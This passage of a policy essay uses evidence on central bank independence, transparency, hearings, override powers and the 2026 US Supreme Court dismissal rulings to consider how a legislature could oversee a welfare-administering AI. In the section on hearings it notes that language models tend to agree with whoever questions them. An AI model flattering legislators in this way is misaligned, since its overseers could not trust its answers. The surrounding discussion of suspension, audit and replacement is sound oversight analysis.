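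Legislators could write some of the wellbeing-optimizing AI's decisions into law as formulas. A law could require a clinic to stay open until eight if its evening patients had waited more than an hour, on average, for four weeks. Residents would know what to expect, and a legislator could explain the rule to them. But the formula would not show whether longer hours improved people's lives, or whether a weekly call from an adviser did more. An AI could study the results and suggest a better formula each year for legislators to vote on. Services would then respond to local conditions every day, but the AI could not change the rules itself.

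## Whether independence produces better results

Even if ministers could set interest rates as quickly as a committee, a legislature might prefer an independent central bank to keep inflation lower. The theory of broken promises predicts that independence will do this, but the prediction is hard to test, partly because a central bank that is independent in law may take orders from the government in practice.

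### How researchers score independence

Most researchers start by scoring a country's central bank law from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence), usually with a method that the economist Alex Cukierman and two colleagues published in 1992. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) applies this method to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. The score depends on how well the law protects the governor's job, how far it puts stable prices ahead of other goals, who decides monetary policy, and how strictly the law limits lending to the government.

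Argentina's 2012 law shows how the scoring works. Bodea and Garriga (2022), in *Central bank independence in Latin America*, give the previous law 0.77 for the governor's protection, 1 for goals, 0.75 for policy and 0.75 for lending, an average of 0.82. The new law gave the bank goals besides stable prices, so the score for goals fell to 0.8 and the average to 0.77.

Central bank independence scores depend on the index used. Eijffinger and de Haan's *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* found striking differences between indices for some central banks, although most indices follow Cukierman's. Garriga adds that earlier datasets left out many developing countries, whose central banks tend to be less independent.

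A more serious problem is that politicians can get round the law through their choice of governor. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, studied 316 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used the governor's biography, press coverage and a survey of 289 academics to judge how political each appointment was. Legal independence rose over the period, but appointments did not become less political. Where the law protected governors better, appointments became more political once the bank gained more control over policy or its own finances.

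A president who can no longer give the governor orders has more reason to appoint a friend. Economists call this a "seesaw effect". Ioannidou and colleagues found less of this effect in countries that were trying to join the European Union or had an IMF support programme. They also found that inflation was lower under governors who had seemed independent when appointed, and that this apparent independence predicted results better than the legal score did.

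But a political past does not prove that a governor takes orders. Baerg, Gray and Willisch (2020) report in *Opportunistic, not Optimal Delegation* that 40% of governors in post-communist countries between 1990 and 2012 had been politicians, including some who ran highly independent banks.

### Comparing countries

The best-known evidence is a 1993 study by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, which compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and 8.5% in Spain, which had one of the least independent. SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023) describes the correlation between independence and low inflation as nearly perfect. Alesina and Summers found no link between independence and economic growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to come with slower growth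 or fewer jobs.

Later researchers have not always found the same pattern across different groups of countries and periods. In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies to see why their results differed. They found significant publication bias, meaning that studies showing an effect were more likely to be published than studies showing none. After allowing for this, they still found that independence reduced inflation.

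It is still unclear how firm that result is. In an earlier version of *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, the results for rich countries depended on the index and years a study used. But the published version concludes that the choice of index does not explain why studies differ.

Newer studies follow the same countries before and after they change their laws. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (Jung, Romelli and Farvaque) covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Its main measure is excess money growth, which is the growth of the money supply minus the growth of real output. This excess tends to push up prices. It fell after reforms that increased independence, but large reforms took ten years to have their full effect. The effect was strongest in democracies and in countries that had not reversed earlier reforms.

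*Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) likewise finds that independence affects inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. But Jung and colleagues note that the correlation between independence and inflation seems to have weakened since the 1990s. This may be because most countries by then had both an independent central bank and low inflation, which left few differences to compare.

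### Which came first

Adam Posen, an economist who later served on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, argued in the 1990s that independence might not be the cause of low inflation. Banks and other lenders lose from inflation, so where they have political influence, they can press for an independent central bank and then defend it when it raises interest rates. A law granting independence may change little in a country where no powerful group will defend the central bank.

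Germany's low inflation could be due to the Bundesbank's independence or to public attitudes. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and supported strict monetary policy, so a less independent Bundesbank might also have kept inflation low. Effective government is another possible cause of low inflation. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) shows that countries with more effective governments had lower inflation between 2000 and 2023.

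Comparing a country before and after a reform controls for anything that stays the same, such as its history, but not for a change in public mood. Bodea and Garriga point out that inflation in Latin America had begun to fall before most of the reforms of the 1990s. People tired of high inflation may have supported both spending cuts and a more independent central bank. Jung and colleagues use statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of the reforms, but no method can fully rule out the influence of an unmeasured shift in opinion.

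Posen's argument also leaves room for laws to matter in some countries. Jung and colleagues describe a theory by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others that reform should work best where rulers are moderately restrained, because it achieves little where they can ignore the law or were already well restrained. This could explain why studies that average over all countries often find small or unstable effects.

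### When presidents lean on central bankers

Some economists have looked for evidence in political pressure on central banks, which can change from month to month while the law and the public stay much the same. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials in the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six.

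A president may call the Federal Reserve's chair just to ask about a recession, so a count of conversations does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore relied on Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns before the 1972 election. The two men spoke 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Drechsel uses a statistical model to find periods when conversations increased, interest rates fell and prices rose, and assumes that pressure was the main reason for the spike in conversations in late 1971.

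In the model, ten extra conversations in a quarter are associated with an immediate fall of one percentage point in interest rates and with prices about 4% higher after several years. Six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises prices by about 7% over a decade, but does not raise output or reduce unemployment.

Because Drechsel defines pressure partly by an initial rise in prices, the results cannot show that pressure raises prices at first. They are better evidence of how large the rise becomes and how long it lasts. Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, also pointed to the many other shocks of the 1970s, such as the United States' decision in 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold. Drechsel tested a general inflation shock from that year and found that prices rose only briefly. Drechsel also found similar results whether the analysis used Nixon alone or added Lyndon Johnson's pressure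 on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s.

Donald Trump criticised the Federal Reserve in public tweets, so researchers can time the pressure to the minute. Francesco Bianchi and colleagues (2023) examined financial markets just before and after these tweets and found that traders came to expect slightly lower interest rates. ProMarket cites this as evidence that the criticism affected expectations of monetary policy. The reaction shows that some investors thought pressure might work, but it does not show that the Federal Reserve gave in.

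The broadest recent evidence comes from changes of central bank governor. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes in 28 countries between 2000 and 2024. They used news reports to class 50 of them (38%) as politically motivated. The share was 48% in emerging economies and 13% in rich ones, and was almost unrelated to the central bank's legal independence.

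After a politically motivated change of central bank governor, interest rates fell and inflation rose. Forecasters also expected political appointees to respond less to inflation. For each additional point of inflation they expected, they predicted that an ordinary governor would set the interest rate 0.73 points higher, but a political appointee only about 0.49 points higher. As inflation rose, real borrowing costs would therefore be lower under a political appointee than under an ordinary governor.

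Unlike Drechsel, Bolhuis and colleagues found that economic growth increased. They followed each country for only two years, so the gain may be temporary, and they found no change in long-term growth forecasts. The theory of broken promises predicts a short-lived gain, which would explain why politicians keep applying pressure. If Drechsel is right that there is no gain even in the short run, politicians are either mistaken or want low rates for another reason, such as cheaper government debt.

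The classification also involves judgement, and the researchers already knew how each country's economy had turned out when they read the news reports. Governments may replace governors because they expect trouble, though Bolhuis and colleagues adjusted for earlier trends in inflation and growth. Inflation was worst under governors with unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government, so some of the harm may come from bad ideas about monetary policy rather than from the loss of independence.

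### Taking power back in Latin America and Turkey

Governments rarely repeal independence outright. Bodea and Garriga counted 44 reforms in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries between 1970 and 2019. Of these, 31 increased independence and 13 reduced it. The increases averaged 0.23 points on the index, and the reductions averaged less than 0.1. Nine of the 13 reductions made it easier for governments to borrow from the central bank.

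Removing the governor was far more common. Over the same period, 234 governors left irregularly and 52 left in the normal way. Irregular departures became less frequent after the reforms of the 1990s, but politics was also calmer then, with fewer coups.

Legal protection can delay a determined government without stopping it. In 2010 Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, tried to dismiss the central bank's governor, Martín Redrado, who had refused to let the government use the bank's reserves to repay foreign debt. A judge reinstated him because the law required Congress to be involved in a dismissal, but he resigned after three weeks of crisis. The bank then lent the government more and more, and the 2012 law followed.

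Even after that law, Argentina's score of 0.77 was well above the 0.48 the United States received on the similar index Haldane used. Yet Argentine inflation passed 200% in 2023. In Ecuador, by contrast, inflation has mostly stayed low since the new constitution of 2008 cut the central bank's score from 0.83 to 0.46, the largest reduction in the region. Ecuador has used the US dollar since 2000, so its government cannot print the money it spends.

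Turkey's central bank is independent in law, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan overruled it. He believed, contrary to most economists, that high interest rates cause inflation. He dismissed Governor Murat Uysal after 16 months and the next governor, Naci Ağbal, after less than five. Ağbal's dismissal, in March 2021, came two days after he raised the policy rate to 19%. His successor began cutting the rate that September and had lowered it to 8.5% by February 2023. Inflation rose from about 20% to a peak of 85% in October 2022, while the economy kept growing. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan accepted a change of course, the central bank raised the rate to 50%, and inflation began to fall in 2024.

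Posen's objection has less force here, because the Turkish public did not suddenly become more tolerant of inflation in 2021. But few politicians share Erdoğan's theory, so Turkey is better evidence of how much damage a president can do than of what an ordinary finance minister would do with the same power.

Such conflicts have become more prominent. In a speech that the Bank for International Settlements published as *Central bank independence* (2026), the Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, described attacks on independence "from Jakarta to Istanbul, from Caracas to Washington". In Washington, the US president's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor had gone to court. Yet reforms after 2016 increased legal independence in 35 cases and reduced it in seven, according to IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt.

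### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The inflation after the pandemic was the first severe test of independence for many central banks. The three in the table all aimed for 2% inflation, though the Federal Reserve's target uses a slightly different price index from the one shown.

| | Inflation when the bank first raised rates | Peak inflation | Total rise in the policy rate | Inflation in December 2023 |
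|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.1% (December 2021) | 11.1% | 5.15 points | 4.0% |
| United States | 7.9% (March 2022) | 9.1% | 5.25 points | 3.4% |
| Euro area | 8.6% (July 2022) | 10.6% | 4.5 points | 2.9% |

Critics conclude that independence did not deliver what its defenders had promised. All three banks acted late, after officials had spent much of 2021 describing the inflation as temporary. Outsiders had warned them, including Summers, who argued in February 2021 that heavy US government spending could cause inflation of a kind not seen for a generation. The delay hurt people whose wages fell behind prices, and no central banker in the table lost their job over it.

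Defenders reply that the main causes of the inflation were shortages after the pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. They think the banks should be judged on how they responded. The banks raised rates faster than they had in decades. Politicians might well have held back, because higher rates made mortgages and government debt more expensive. Inflation then fell without the deep recession that many economists had expected. US unemployment was 3.6% when the Federal Reserve began raising rates and 3.7% at the end of 2023.

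Defenders can explain the late start. If people trust a central bank to bring inflation down eventually, it can wait out a temporary shock without wages and prices spiralling. Bolhuis and colleagues mention this possibility, and their figures are consistent with it. When inflation came in one point higher than expected, inflation forecasts for the coming year rose by 0.36 points under ordinary governors and by 0.79 points under political appointees. But for many months, observers can't tell whether a central bank is waiting because people trust it or because it has misread the economy.

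The episode cannot settle the dispute, because nearly every rich country had an independent central bank and there was no similar group without one for comparison. Energy prices also fell in 2023, which would have reduced inflation whether or not central banks were independent. Independence does not fully explain the large rate rises either. The IMF's *Strengthen Central Bank Independence to Protect the World Economy* (2024) points out that reforms since the 2008 crisis had made the financial system strong enough to withstand them.

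Events from 2021 to 2023 count against the idea that independent experts will avoid large mistakes. They give some support to the weaker claim that such experts will correct a mistake even when the correction is unpopular. Kydland and Prescott's theory depends only on the weaker claim, because it concerns temptation rather than forecasting skill.

### Using this evidence for other policies

Together, these studies make it likely that political control of interest rates raises inflation in countries where politicians want low rates. They provide much less evidence about policies where politicians face no such temptation, such as clinic hours.

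All the delegates in these studies were also people, and results depended heavily on who they were. A wellbeing-optimizing AI would have no personal ties to politicians and would not seek reappointment, but the seesaw effect could still occur. Ministers who could no longer decide clinic hours would have more reason to influence the choice of model, its instructions or the wording of the survey. A law that protected only the AI's daily decisions would let them do so, much as many central bank laws let presidents appoint allies.

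If a large central bank reform takes ten years to have its full effect, a legislature needs a long record to judge it. An AI system might go through many versions in that time, and an early version's record would be a poor guide to a later one. Even so, a two-year trial in randomly chosen towns could provide better evidence than Alesina and Summers had from three decades of data, provided the government did not replace the model during the trial.

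## Whether disclosure, hearings and dismissal control the delegate

A delegate with a good record will still make mistakes, and its overseers need ways to discover them and respond. Rost expects disclosure, justification and consequences, the three parts of accountability, to fail together when the delegate is a superintelligence. Consequences are already weak in central banking. Central banks publish a great deal and their officials attend regular hearings, but few central bankers in rich countries have lost their jobs over a bad decision.

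### The transcripts in the Fed's archives

From the 1970s the Federal Reserve recorded the meetings of its rate-setting committee, the FOMC, to help staff write the minutes. The members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and then agreed to publish all future ones after five years.

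Greenspan had told Congress that members of the Federal Open Market Committee tested half-formed ideas on one another, and that he feared publicity would reduce the record of their meetings to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The episode gave researchers transcripts from members who thought they were speaking privately and from members who knew that the public would eventually read their words. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) uses them to test two predictions. Members who care about their reputations might prepare more thoroughly, which economists call the discipline effect, and they might also avoid standing out, which is the conformity effect.

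Both effects should be stronger among newcomers. In a simple version of the theory, observers judge a member by combining new evidence with what they already know, and

weight on new evidence = precision of new evidence ÷ (precision of new evidence + precision of existing knowledge)

where precision measures how reliable the information is. Suppose that publication raises the precision of new evidence from 1 to 3. For a newcomer about whom observers know little (a precision of 1), the weight on new evidence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. For a veteran about whom they know a lot (a precision of 9), it rises only from 0.1 to 0.25. The newcomer's reputation therefore depends more on what the transcripts show.

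Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings and measured how the gap between them changed after 1993. Simply comparing meetings before and after 1993 would be misleading, because the economy changed too and gave members different things to discuss. The researchers used a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each statement deals with each topic. They also separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, from the more spontaneous debate about policy.

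After 1993 the meetings became more scripted, and members interacted less and used more numbers. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers increased their use of numbers relative to veterans and covered more topics, which suggests better preparation. In the policy debate, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less of the language of dissent, which suggests conformity.

To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues adapted Google's method for ranking web pages. They counted a member as influential if other members later discussed the topics the member raised, especially if those other members were influential themselves. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. Their measure tracks whose topics the committee took up, not whether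 it set better interest rates.

Members can also negotiate their disagreements outside the meeting, and Calomiris (2020) thinks they do so when the disagreements are embarrassing. He reports that the Fed's governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. The transcripts cannot be the whole reason for the decline, because the presidents of the Fed's regional banks faced the same publicity and dissented 72 times in the same 20 years.

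An AI has no career, so publicity would not make it prepare harder or hide its doubts to protect its reputation. Its operators do have careers, so a law requiring them to publish the AI's instructions and test results would give them more reason to test carefully, and perhaps also to choose a conventional system to avoid blame. Even a complete log of the AI's work would not include a conversation in which a minister asked its operators to change its instructions.

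Publishing the log would also be harder than publishing a transcript, because a wellbeing-optimizing AI would work from records about patients and unemployed people that a government could not release. The government could immediately publish the instructions, each change of model and the overall effects, and give independent auditors access to the rest.

### Information that few people can use

More disclosure helps only if somebody understands it. Heldt and Herzog (2021), in *The Limits of Transparency*, call accountability "meaningful" when it rests on a genuine understanding of the situation. They argue that this is difficult when a few institutions employ most of the experts. Outsiders find the specialised subject inaccessible, and the experts may have biases or conflicts of interest. For example, the economists best able to criticise a central bank may have trained with its staff or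 hope to work there.

The same difficulty could be worse with an AI. The engineers who best understand a model often work for the company that sells it, so a legislature that hired them as advisers would be asking them to find fault with a former or future employer. It could employ its own engineers instead, but would have to pay enough to keep them.

The Bank of England has tried to make its disclosures more useful to outsiders. In November 2025 it published each member's own reasoning for the first time, after five members had voted to hold the rate at 4% and four to cut it. Unlike a tally of votes, the statements showed that Andrew Bailey was the closest of the five to changing his mind, and in December he voted for a cut. MPs can also quote a member's argument back to him or her months later, when they know how the economy turned out.

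The Federal Reserve, by contrast, has begun to disclose less. In June 2026, at his first press conference as chair, Kevin Warsh said the Fed had stopped giving markets guidance about its next interest rate moves. He had also sharply shortened the statement it issues after each meeting. According to *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026), Warsh thinks financial markets have come to depend too much on such guidance, which he considers more useful in a crisis or a downturn. Many economists agree that markets depend on it too much.

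Analysts expect larger swings in stock and bond prices. George Pearkes of Bespoke Investment Group thought the change might add about a quarter of a percentage point to mortgage rates. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes former insiders as alarmed about the harm the new approach could do.

Guidance is about what a central bank might do next, while the bank is accountable for what it has already done. A chair who refuses to hint at December's decision can still explain October's fully. The shorter statement matters more because it gives the public less of the committee's reasoning when people are paying attention.

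The change also shows how much of the Fed's openness depends on its chair. US law requires the Fed to record its votes on monetary policy, with the reasons, and report them to Congress each year. The statement after each meeting is only a custom, which Greenspan began in February 1994. In Britain the law requires the Bank of England to publish minutes that show how each member voted, so a new governor could not choose to stop publishing them. A legislature that relied on an agency's voluntary disclosures about an AI could lose them when the agency got a new head or the company that supplied the AI updated it.

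### What legislators ask

At a hearing, legislators can ask about things the central bank did not choose to publish. In *Central Banks in Parliaments* (2020), Nicolò Fraccaroli, Alessandro Giovannini and Jean-François Jamet used text analysis to study hearings of the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve between 1999 and 2019. What the hearings covered depended mostly on the banks' legal objectives. When unemployment was higher, less of the discussion was about price stability. The tone was more negative when the economy was more uncertain and when inflation was further from the bank's aim.

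These results suggest that legislators pay attention to the bank's mandate and performance. Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey's *Deliberative Accountability in Parliamentary Committees* (2022) also found that British parliamentary hearings on monetary policy were less partisan than those on taxes and spending, where the witnesses are often ministers.

Neither study shows that hearings change interest rates. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because central bankers respond to the same bad inflation figures that prompt hostile questions. It is easier to find cases where legislators changed what a central bank disclosed. The Fed's transcripts became public because members of Congress kept asking what records existed.

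Legislators could question a wellbeing-optimizing AI built from a language model directly, but they could rely less on its answers than on a governor's. If Bailey tells MPs that he will look again at a forecast, he can do it, and they can check at the next hearing. If an AI made the same promise, nothing would change unless somebody altered its instructions. Language models also tend to agree with the people questioning them, so the AI might agree with legislators from opposing parties in turn. Legislators would learn more from a witness with the power to change the system, who could bring the AI to answer detailed questions.

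### Letters from the governor

In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target. The letter explains why inflation has moved, what the committee is doing about it and when it expects inflation to return to the target. If inflation is still outside that range three months later, the governor must write again. Inflation in September 2026 was 3.5%, high enough to require a letter.

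The first open letter came in April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1%. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, wrote 14 in all, most of them between 2008 and 2012. His successor, Mark Carney, had to write one in February 2015 because inflation was too low, at 0.5%.

The governor faces no penalty for having to write a letter, and people may stop reading the letters if they come every three months. The letters are still useful because the Chancellor replies in public. A Chancellor who accepts the governor's explanation shares responsibility for letting inflation return to target slowly, and one who rejects it has to say what the committee should have done. The public reply makes it harder for ministers to blame the Bank later for a policy they approved.

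A legislature could adopt the same rule for an AI, provided it could specify what result counted as a miss. An official should write and sign the letter, not the AI. An AI could produce a fluent explanation in seconds without anyone having to admit a failure, whereas a governor has to sign an admission that inflation is off target. An official who had to sign would have a reason to find out what went wrong before the next letter was due.

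### Powers that governments have never used

If elected politicians reject a central bank's explanation, some of them can overrule it. The table compares the override powers of three countries.

| | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule the bank | The Treasury, after consulting the governor | The government, after failing to agree with the bank | The finance minister, with the cabinet's approval, after consulting the governor |
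| Form | An order, only in extreme economic circumstances | An order that sets the policy | A written directive that must be specific and state how long it lasts |
| What Parliament receives | The order, which lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it | Both sides' explanations | The directive, which the government must also publish |
| Times used | None | None | None |

Even if both Houses approve it, a British order lapses after three months.

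The Canadian government's power to direct its central bank grew out of a fight over dismissal. In 1961 John Diefenbaker's government tried to remove the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, whose policy it considered too strict. The House of Commons passed a government bill declaring his post vacant without hearing him, but the Senate rejected it after one of its committees heard him. Coyne resigned the next day, saying that the Senate had cleared his name. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could direct the bank if it did so openly. Parliament put this into law in 1967. Canadians generally expect a governor who received a directive to resign.

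Governments have never used these powers, perhaps because central banks avoid conflict, knowing that ministers could overrule them. The Reserve Bank of Australia avoided conflict in this way when Paul Keating threatened to use his power in the 1980s. Or ministers may find an open override too embarrassing to attempt, in which case the power does little to control the bank. The Australian threats support the first explanation, but private threats also avoid the publicity that makes an override acceptable.

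Public overrides suit rare disputes about an entire policy, but not the frequent corrections that an AI's daily changes would need. A law could let a local manager reverse a single change by recording a one-line reason. It could require the formal procedure only when a minister wanted to alter the AI's goal or limits, since that affects every town and is easier to abuse.

### Two rulings on the same day

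The United States has no override power of this kind. The president chooses the Fed's governors, subject to Senate approval, and can dismiss them only "for cause". They serve staggered 14-year terms. No president had tried to dismiss one until August 2025.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about protection from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it ruled by six votes to three that President Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without showing cause. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that protection like Slaughter's is "contrary to the separation of powers" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on to create independent agencies. The law firm Jones Day (2026) concludes that no law can now protect the principal officers of executive agencies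 from dismissal by the president, though the ruling did not settle the position of junior officers and civil servants.

In the second case, the justices kept the protection for the Fed by five votes to four. The case began when William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor appointed by President Biden, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had described two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Trump called on her to resign within half an hour of Pulte publishing the accusation, and announced her dismissal five days later.

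Cook denies the accusation. Tucker and Wiseman (2026), in *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, report her lawyer saying that one document contained an isolated error and that an earlier application to the same lender had called the property a vacation home. No prosecutor has charged her. She calls the accusation a pretext and says the president wants to remove her because she would not give in to pressure over interest rates.

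### What counts as a reason to dismiss a governor

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court rejected arguments that would have let presidents dismiss governors more or less freely. The government said that courts could not review a president's reasons. The majority replied that Congress had required a cause, so a court must be able to check that one exists. The government also said that a court could not keep Cook in post during her lawsuit and could only award her back pay if she won. The majority disagreed because a president could then remove a governor unlawfully and still have a vacancy to fill.

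The remaining argument was about what "cause" means. The government thought it covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook thought it covered only ineligibility for office or poor performance in it, which would have excluded anything she had done privately before joining the Fed. The majority found the first definition too lenient and the second too strict. It set a "substantial threshold" without fully defining it. Under this test, judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. They should also ask whether it shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants a more agreeable replacement.

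The justices reasoned that if any past mistake could justify dismissal, knowing this would affect how all governors voted, not just Cook. The threat of dismissal would then control their decisions even if no president ever carried it out.

The majority decided the case on the narrower point that Trump had not given Cook proper notice or a chance to respond. She was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline, though not to a trial. The justices did not decide whether Trump could ultimately dismiss her. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that nothing prevented the president from trying again if he followed the procedure.

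The majority also held that the protection itself is constitutional, although the government had not disputed this. The majority relied on the Fed's "unique historical status and role", regarding it as the modern successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress chartered those banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept both largely free of presidential control. Alexander Hamilton had argued in 1790 that people would not trust a national bank if they suspected the government of manipulating it.

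Critics of the ruling doubt that the history justifies treating the Fed differently. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" with the Slaughter ruling and thought the issue deserved more than a few paragraphs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas would have either left the question alone or struck down the Fed's protection too. Robert Hockett, a law professor at Cornell, told Talking Points Memo for *SCOTUS’ Narrow Protection of the Fed* (2026) that the justices had disguised "a massive difference in degree" as a difference in kind. He thought they protected the Fed because interfering with it could cause a financial disaster, and that the same reasoning might protect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

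The historical comparison has another weakness. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and the president appointed the other five and could remove them. All seven of the Fed's governors are presidential appointees, so in that respect they resemble the five directors the president could remove. The majority answers that the Fed need only follow the principle behind the early banks, which was to keep politics out of monetary policy.

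### What has happened to Lisa Cook since

The White House tried again within weeks. In August 2026 it told Cook that Trump was considering removing her and gave her until the 26th to respond. In October it set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there was cause to remove her. Its three members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, Andrea Lucas, whom he chose to lead the federal agency on employment discrimination, and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*).

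Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that both sides asked the judge on 6 November to pause Cook's lawsuit. On 17 November her lawyers said that she would not take part in the hearing because the outcome was already decided. The administration had warned that it might hold her absence against her, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is scheduled for 14 December, and Cook was still a governor at the start of that month.

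If Trump dismisses her again, judges will probably have to decide whether a hearing before the president's own appointees gave her a fair chance to respond, and whether the allegation is serious enough to justify removing her. In Britain, the Bank of England can remove an external member of its monetary policy committee only on limited grounds, such as long absence or unfitness, and only with the Chancellor's consent. Requiring two institutions to agree prevents one politician from bringing the accusation, choosing the panel and making the final decision, though it does not guarantee fairness.

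In *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (Rugaber, 2026), Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia, says that the Fed's independence has survived but is weaker than before. The Fed is now the only independent body left in Washington, so the general principle of independent, non-political judgement has less support.

### Why the Fed's protection is hard to copy in America

Kydland and Prescott, Blinder and Tucker all argue from the nature of the task, considering whether politicians would be tempted to break promises or whether the work needs patience and expertise. If US law applied these tests, Congress could insulate any agency whose work met them. A carbon price authority would have a strong claim, because investors need to believe that the price will last.

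After these rulings, such an authority would first need a historical precedent. The Congressional Research Service suggests that judges may look for similar founding-era bodies when they assess other agencies. An agency's function may also matter, because the Supreme Court left open whether Congress could protect officials who perform tasks that the executive branch has not traditionally handled. But that test also depends on tradition, and no early Congress set up a bank-like body to price pollution.

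An agency that ran a wellbeing-optimizing AI would have an even weaker claim. Opening clinics and helping people find work are ordinary executive tasks, so the president could probably dismiss the agency's head at will and appoint someone willing to rewrite the AI's instructions. Congress might instead try to forbid the president by law to change the software. No court has considered such a law, but judges who will not let Congress shield a commissioner from the president seem unlikely to let it shield a program that exercises the same power.

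Congress could still write limits on the AI into law, require the agency to publish any change in the AI's instructions, or replace some of its discretion with formulas. It could also put the AI in an office that serves Congress, like the Congressional Budget Office, but under the Supreme Court's 1986 ruling in Bowsher v. Synar, such an office can advise but cannot carry out the law. The states have more freedom, because their own constitutions determine how far a governor controls state agencies.

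The rulings do not apply outside the United States. Britain's Parliament, for example, could give an AI agency very strong protection and remove it a year later. Other countries could still learn from the majority's point about the threat of dismissal, because that threat would influence the people who run an AI as much as it influences central bankers.

### What it would mean to dismiss software

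Dismissing an official takes power away from someone who has misused it and warns successors not to do the same. Switching off an AI also takes its power away, but it does not deter the next model, which will behave better only if engineers find the fault and correct it. An inquiry into the failure therefore matters more than the removal itself.

In other ways software is easier to replace than a governor. A government can test a new model on ten years of past cases before letting it make decisions, which it cannot do with a new governor. It can also keep the old model to investigate what went wrong, but technology companies regularly retire old versions, so the contract must stop the supplier from withdrawing it.

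A minister could also abuse the power to replace a model. Every model makes some mistakes, so a minister who wanted a model that favoured certain towns could always cite an error as an excuse. The Supreme Court's test for governors would help prevent this. The law could require the minister to identify the fault, publish the evidence and show that the replacement does better on the same cases. Since the model would not contest its replacement, an independent auditor could respond on behalf of the people who use the services.

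Cook keeps her job while her lawsuit continues, because removing her first would do much of the damage that the law is meant to prevent. For an AI, the opposite rule seems safer. A minister should be able to suspend it immediately, without proving anything, and let local managers run the services. To stop ministers from using suspension to quietly abolish the AI, the law could make a suspension lapse after 28 days unless the legislature approved it, as Britain's override orders do. Ministers could then turn the system off quickly, but installing a more obedient one would take longer.

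### Who would answer for it

Somebody would still have to take the blame, as the central bankers at Dhar's lunch pointed out. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" with machines that learn. Their makers and operators cannot fully predict what the machines will do, so it can seem unfair to hold either responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

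From 2015 Australia's Robodebt scheme used software much simpler than an AI to compare people's benefits with their tax records. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so people who had worked for only a few months seemed to owe money for the months when they had not worked. The government wrongly demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people. In 2023 a royal commission found the scheme unlawful and criticised ministers and senior officials by name. It could name them because people had chosen the method, lawyers had warned against it, and documents showed who knew. If an AI had gradually arrived at a harmful rule by itself, the commission might have found no such documents.

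The law could prevent this by naming one official in advance. People sometimes accept responsibility for technical failures they did not personally cause, as the OBR's chair did when outsiders gained early access to one of its reports. But naming someone who could not prevent the harm would be unfair, so the official would need the power to approve each new version of the AI, see its records, limit what it could change and suspend it without asking permission. British banks have had to name a responsible senior manager for each main activity in a similar way since 2016, and regulators can penalise managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules.

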